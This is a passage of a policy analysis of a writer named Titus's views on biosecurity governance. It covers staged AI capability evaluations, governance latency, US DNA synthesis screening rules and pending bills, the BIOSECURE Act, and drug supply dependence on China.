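They suggest starting with tests that require few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In the first of three tests in their computer hacking example, the model receives the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably can't find flaws in the real world. If it succeeds, a harder test is justified, because success with this help is only weak evidence of real-world ability.

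The same approach would suit biology. An evaluator could start with written questions, move on to computer-based tasks, and pay for a laboratory trial only if the model did well. Most of today's leading models would need further testing after the first step, since they already score highly on written tests, but stopping there could still save the developers of weaker models a lot of money.

Mougan and colleagues don't have numerical thresholds either. They say that researchers still need to work out how much information is enough and when two tests are equally good, and that the final balance requires a value judgement. Their method is still more useful than Titus's when evidence is missing, because it gives the regulator a next step. The precautionary principle, which is also binding in the EU, supports further testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.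 Titus asks for continuous reassessment, but doesn't say what should trigger it or when a developer has done enough. The two approaches could be combined, using tests of increasing difficulty to provide the evidence for assigning a zone.

Titus says no single actor can choose the zone. He wants technical experts to assess what a system can do, specialists to judge its effects in practice, governing bodies to consider wider risks, and affected communities to describe the consequences for them. He does not expect them to agree. In The Connected Ideas Project's *Legitimacy Without Consensus*, he argues that a disputed decision can still be legitimate if the process records dissent, gives the people affected a hearing, makes a named decision-maker answerable, and allows revision when the evidence changes. He says requiring consensus gives incumbents a veto and makes inaction the default.

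This is a reasonable way to run most regulation, but he doesn't say who would make the final decision. Promising to revise a decision later also helps little if the decision is to release something that nobody can take back. For those decisions, inaction may be a good default, and a veto for security officials would be easier to defend than for an ordinary drug-discovery tool.

### Twelve hours, twelve weeks, twelve months

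Revising a decision only helps if institutions notice the problem and act in time. In The Connected Ideas Project's *Governance Latency by Design*, Titus divides the delay into three parts. He would shorten detection latency, the time it takes to notice harmful or unusual behaviour, with monitoring and audit records. To shorten interpretation latency, the time it takes to agree that the behaviour requires action, he would use clear authority and rehearsed procedures. For execution latency, the time it takes to carry out an effective response, he would use gradual deployment and systems that operators can roll back.

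In *The Tempo Thesis*, published by The Connected Ideas Project in April 2026, Titus describes a hypothetical surveillance system that detects a biological threat in twelve hours. Officials then need twelve weeks to interpret the finding and twelve months to put a policy into effect. Instant detection would shorten this roughly fifteen-month process by only twelve hours. Titus cites the BIOSECURE Act as a real case of a years-long delay in execution.

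Titus says that the response to a biological threat should fit within its doubling time, the time it takes for the number of cases to double. If cases doubled every three days, a single case would become about 268 million after twelve weeks, or 28 doublings. A real outbreak would slow well before then as people changed their behaviour or became immune, and doctors would not wait for a finished policy. The arithmetic still shows why interpretation matters. It also suggests that Titus's target is stricter than it needs to be, because a response that misses the three-day deadline can still do a great deal of good. For example, acting fifteen days sooner would prevent five doublings and leave one thirty-second as many cases.

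To save that time, he suggests approving some emergency measures in advance and writing rules in parts that officials can update separately. Both seem worthwhile whatever the risk from AI turns out to be. But while a faster response limits the damage from a release, it can't reverse the release or recover an AI model that people have already downloaded.

The idea of latency also weakens his case against strict rules. Titus writes that demands for zero risk are "not irrational" when people doubt that institutions will catch small failures before they grow. He thinks the solution is faster institutions and that bans avoid the problem. But by his own account, American institutions are still slow. Until they are faster, his reasoning supports more precaution for red-zone technologies than his warnings about overregulation suggest.

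## What does he want the United States to do about DNA screening and competition with China?

Titus wants the United States to set baseline security standards for companies that make synthetic DNA and revise them as the technology changes. He also wants the country to rebuild its capacity to manufacture drugs and other biological products, so that it depends less on China. He has written far more about manufacturing than about screening. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether screening should be compulsory for every supplier, which is now the main screening question before Congress.

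### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which posts them the molecule. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier first uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it. Many suppliers also keep records, so investigators can trace a dangerous product to its buyer even if the order passed the checks.

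Screening relies on the fact that a digital design can't infect anyone until someone makes it. This fits Titus's view that AI helps much more with design than with building. A check on the physical DNA works whether a person or a model produced the design, and it still works after a developer releases a model that can't be recalled. Screening would be worth having even if AI added nothing to the risk, so people who disagree about how much AI adds can still agree on screening.

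But the software can only flag what it recognises. In 2023 Titus asked whether AI-generated sequences would pass screening more easily than sequences made by experts. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Microsoft-led study in *Science* found that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins could evade the screening software then in use, but detection improved greatly once developers updated it. This supports Titus's view that a fixed standard will go out of date, though it doesn't settle the comparison with experts.

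### Rules that change with the technology

Titus set out that view in The Connected Ideas Project's *Rewriting the Rules*, a 2024 essay on a white paper about gene synthesis from the NSCEB. American screening then relied largely on voluntary guidelines, and the paper questioned whether these were enough. Titus welcomed its proposal for a repeating cycle with four steps:

1. Set baseline standards for screening sequences and customers, after trying them out in pilot programmes.
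2. Test the standards in regular exercises that look for weaknesses.
3. Learn from research and from reports of suspicious activity.
4. Use the lessons to update the standards.

The third step concerns how suppliers report suspicious orders. Titus writes that many report an order only when it looks extremely suspicious, so officials get little data on whether their lists of worrying sequences are any good. The commission's paper proposed tiered reporting, with automated reports for lower-risk activity and detailed reports for the most serious cases. This would probably produce more useful information without giving suppliers too much paperwork.

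The standards would cover companies based in the United States or shipping to it. That seems to require some legal force, but Titus never uses the word "mandatory" and warns that rigid rules could stifle the field. The paper also left open whether the government or a public-private partnership should run the system.

### What the rules require in late 2026

American screening has mostly developed in response to events. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private groups began to take precautions. Suppliers formed a consortium for voluntary safeguards in 2009. In April 2024, a Biden White House framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. A year later, President Trump told agencies to revise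 or replace that framework in an executive order on biological research, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who spends federal life-science money on synthetic DNA or RNA must buy from a certified supplier. The supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators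 can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

This is close to what Titus described in 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and attack the screening systems to find their weaknesses. The old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new policy differs most from his description on revision, because it calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow given how quickly AI design tools have improved. NIST's work depends on available funding, and the policy won't be in full force until October 2027, almost two and a half years after Trump's order.

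Its biggest gap is that it covers only federally funded research. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do. Congress could close the gap, and several bills are pending:

- **S. 3741**, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate the security of DNA synthesis, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).
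- **H.R. 10197**, a House bill on the same subject, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on its introduction in August 2026, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) shows.
- **H.R. 3029** is narrower and would support technical standards for screening. It passed the House and reached the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

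None of the bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, and NTI already treats the next Congress as the realistic target. NTI wants a combined bill that covers every supplier and requires a review of the rules every two years.

Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise, appeared in June 2026 with 69 initial signatories from AI, national security, the life sciences and other fields. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a former Navy secretary, and executives of companies that make synthetic DNA. Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI's power, also signed. The letter calls the evidence on present-day AI risk "genuinely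 mixed" and argues that the case for screening doesn't depend on it.

Titus is not among the original or later signatories. Many supporters never sign open letters, so this is weak evidence of his view, but the policy essays he published up to March 2026 don't discuss a mandate either. A mandate seems consistent with his principle of matching oversight to the size and reversibility of a harm, because the possible harm is enormous and the checks are fairly cheap. But when he joined Vigilance, he argued that controlling access is becoming unreliable, and screening is a form of access control. He may therefore think screening is useful but less important than preparing for an outbreak.

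### The commission's warning about China

The NSCEB's final report of April 2025 is mainly about competition. The commission found that China was quickly moving towards dominance in biotechnology after treating it as a strategic priority for twenty years. It urged the United States to act within three years and spend at least $15 billion over five years. On biosecurity, it asked Congress to direct the executive branch to promote safe, secure and responsible research, and wanted to stop China from obtaining large or sensitive collections of American biological data.

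Titus helped write these recommendations to Congress, but his own essays have a different emphasis. In March 2026 he told company founders and investors, who might make money from the same policies, that the government would be slow and that anyone who waited for the commission's whole programme would be too late. He was most interested in its proposals for manufacturing, such as shared facilities where companies could test production before building full-size plants, and purchase commitments from the Defense Department.

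He sees safety as a condition for growth, not something that slows the United States in this competition. In The Connected Ideas Project's essay on gene synthesis, he argues that sound security lets society enjoy the technology's benefits, and that a country that acts early can set the standard for others. One could add that a serious accident or attack would frighten the public and probably lead to much harsher rules.

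The argument works well for DNA synthesis. Major American suppliers have endorsed screening rules for the whole domestic market, partly because such rules would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. The argument is less convincing where safety would require a company to give up a profitable product. Some precautions cost companies money even when their competitors follow the same rules, and governments may still need to require them.

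### How the BIOSECURE Act picks its targets

Titus's most detailed writing on China policy is The Connected Ideas Project's *From Blacklists to Blueprints*, an April 2026 essay on the BIOSECURE Act. Congress passed the act in December 2025 as Section 851 of the annual defence bill. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the act bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and from contracting with a business that uses that company's equipment or services to carry out the contract. A university with a federal contract could therefore have to replace a Chinese DNA sequencing machine it uses for that work.

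Earlier versions of the bill named five companies, but the final version names none and instead provides two routes to designation. The first covers companies that are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) and are involved in biotechnology equipment or services. The second covers companies that are under a foreign adversary's control, work in biotechnology and pose a security risk, for example by giving an adversary data on people's genes and proteins. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) leads that process.

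| | Companies on the Pentagon's list | Companies that meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Automatic for those involved in biotechnology | OMB decides with other agencies |
| Right to respond | None under this act | 90 days to contest the decision |
| Start of the ban | 60 days after new procurement rules | 90 days after new procurement rules |
| Existing contracts | No protection for companies already listed | Protection for five years |

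Titus compares the change with the history of malware detection. Early antivirus programs looked for files that matched known malicious software, but attackers produced new variants faster than anyone could catalogue them. Later programs looked for suspicious behaviour instead. He says a law naming five companies would have been obsolete within a year, because companies can restructure or set up subsidiaries, whereas criteria still apply to a company that changes its name.

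The comparison is useful, but it makes the act look better than it is. The automatic route still depends on a list of names, and the criteria only take effect when officials use them to produce another list. Security software can react to suspicious behaviour in seconds, while OMB has a year to produce its first list. Duane Morris' *Biosecure Act Positioned for Vote in U.S. Senate* (2025) describes a right to contest a designation and possibly have it removed after changes to the business. This is fair to companies but slows the process further.

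Flexible criteria also have a drawback that Titus plays down. In European Biotechnology's *Trump administration tables new version of BIOSECURE Act*, Jeremy Levin, a prominent biotechnology executive, said that an OMB-run list "inevitably opens the door to broader, changeable restrictions by administrative action". A drug company may need the same manufacturing partner for ten years, and it can't easily plan around a list that officials can change. Titus considers this flexibility the act's main strength. He may be right about security, but his employer sells drug-discovery technology and could gain if American companies avoid Chinese suppliers.

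### When the bans will bind

Titus is more critical of the timetable. OMB must produce its list, officials must rewrite the federal procurement rules, and the bans begin 60 or 90 days after that. He estimates that the act may not take full effect until 2028 or later, so he uses it as an example of governance latency.

He says OMB's list will come "no earlier than December 2026", but the one-year limit is a deadline, so OMB was free to publish sooner. He also says that existing agreements are protected for five years, but he omits an exception. According to Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign-Linked Biotech*, companies already on the Pentagon's list get no such protection and face the bans 60 days after the rules change. The companies that most worry officials may therefore be affected somewhat sooner than his essay suggests.

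The deadline falls in mid-December 2026. As of early December there was no sign that OMB had published the list.

Meanwhile, in October 2026, the administration blocked imports from BGI, a Chinese genomics company at the centre of the BIOSECURE debate, and its affiliates over alleged ties to forced labour (ABC News, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*, 2026). *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the administration also proposed that month to screen or prohibit certain deals with Chinese life-science companies. The import ban is the sort of measure against named companies that Titus considers outdated, and it came before the system he prefers had produced a list.

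### The drug supply beyond the act's reach

Titus acknowledges that even a prompt ban would not affect most of the American drug supply. The act governs federal purchases, contracts, grants and loans, but most patients get their medicines through commercial supply chains. He takes his figures largely from a study by Business Executives for National Security, a non-partisan group. About 91% of American prescriptions are for generic drugs. India supplies many of the finished pills, but it imports 80% of its active ingredients from China.

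Chemists make active ingredients from simpler chemicals called key starting materials. Titus reports that China is the only supplier of these materials for 679 active ingredients, compared with 44 for the United States and the European Union together. A Chinese export ban could therefore cause shortages of drugs that American hospitals buy from India.

He claims that the act at least addresses the 27% of military drug purchases that depend on Chinese suppliers. This is probably an overstatement, because the bans apply to biotechnology equipment and services from designated companies, and many firms that make ordinary drug chemicals may never be designated.

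Titus wants the United States to make more of these products itself. He relies on Wright's Law, the observation that costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. China has made more, so its costs are lower and it wins more orders. An American company can't attract investors until it has good yields, which require production experience. Titus saw this problem at a pilot plant, where an organism that grew well in a 500-litre tank lost a third of its yield at 5,000 litres, and an engineer had to work out why without a manual. He thinks government purchases, shared facilities and patient investors could break the cycle.

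This is plausible for new products such as engineered proteins, where no country has a settled lead, but much less so for old generic drugs. Titus cites estimates that labour in India and China costs about a tenth of what Western companies pay, and more experience won't remove that difference. Making cheap antibiotics in the United States would probably need a permanent subsidy, which may be worth paying for as insurance but not as an investment that eventually pays for itself. He also supports stockpiling active ingredients, though he points out that stockpiles run out in a long crisis.

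### Does a race make biology less safe?

Titus often describes biotechnology as a race. This could lead companies and officials to cut corners if they think coming second would be a disaster. It could also lead rival countries to stop working together on diseases that threaten them both.

The race Titus describes is mostly about building factories, so haste is less worrying than it would be in a race to release AI models. A country can build an antibiotics plant quickly without weakening its rules on dangerous pathogens. But in April's *The Tempo Thesis*, he tells technology companies that the advantage often goes to whatever "reaches operational deployment first". Three months earlier, he had accepted that developers should sometimes delay a product until institutions can handle it. He hasn't explained how a company should choose between deploying quickly and waiting, and a company that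 believes it is in a race will usually prefer to deploy quickly.

In his 2024 essay, Titus hopes that American standards will encourage other countries to adopt similar ones. He has also written about ways to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes how American standards could spread without a treaty. If suppliers must screen to sell to Americans, foreign companies competing for those customers have a commercial reason to adopt the same checks. But this requirement gives a Chinese supplier no reason to screen orders from Chinese laboratories, so it can't replace an agreement with China.

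The BIOSECURE Act restricts purchasing and does not stop scientists from studying an outbreak together. It may still hurt such work indirectly, and The Fulcrum reports concern about its effect on international scientific collaboration. In his recent essays, Titus discusses coordination with allies but says very little about working with China. An epidemic that began in China could reach the United States whichever country led in biomanufacturing, and early warning would depend partly on Chinese scientists sharing what they know. Titus hasn't said how the United States could protect that cooperation while cutting commercial ties.
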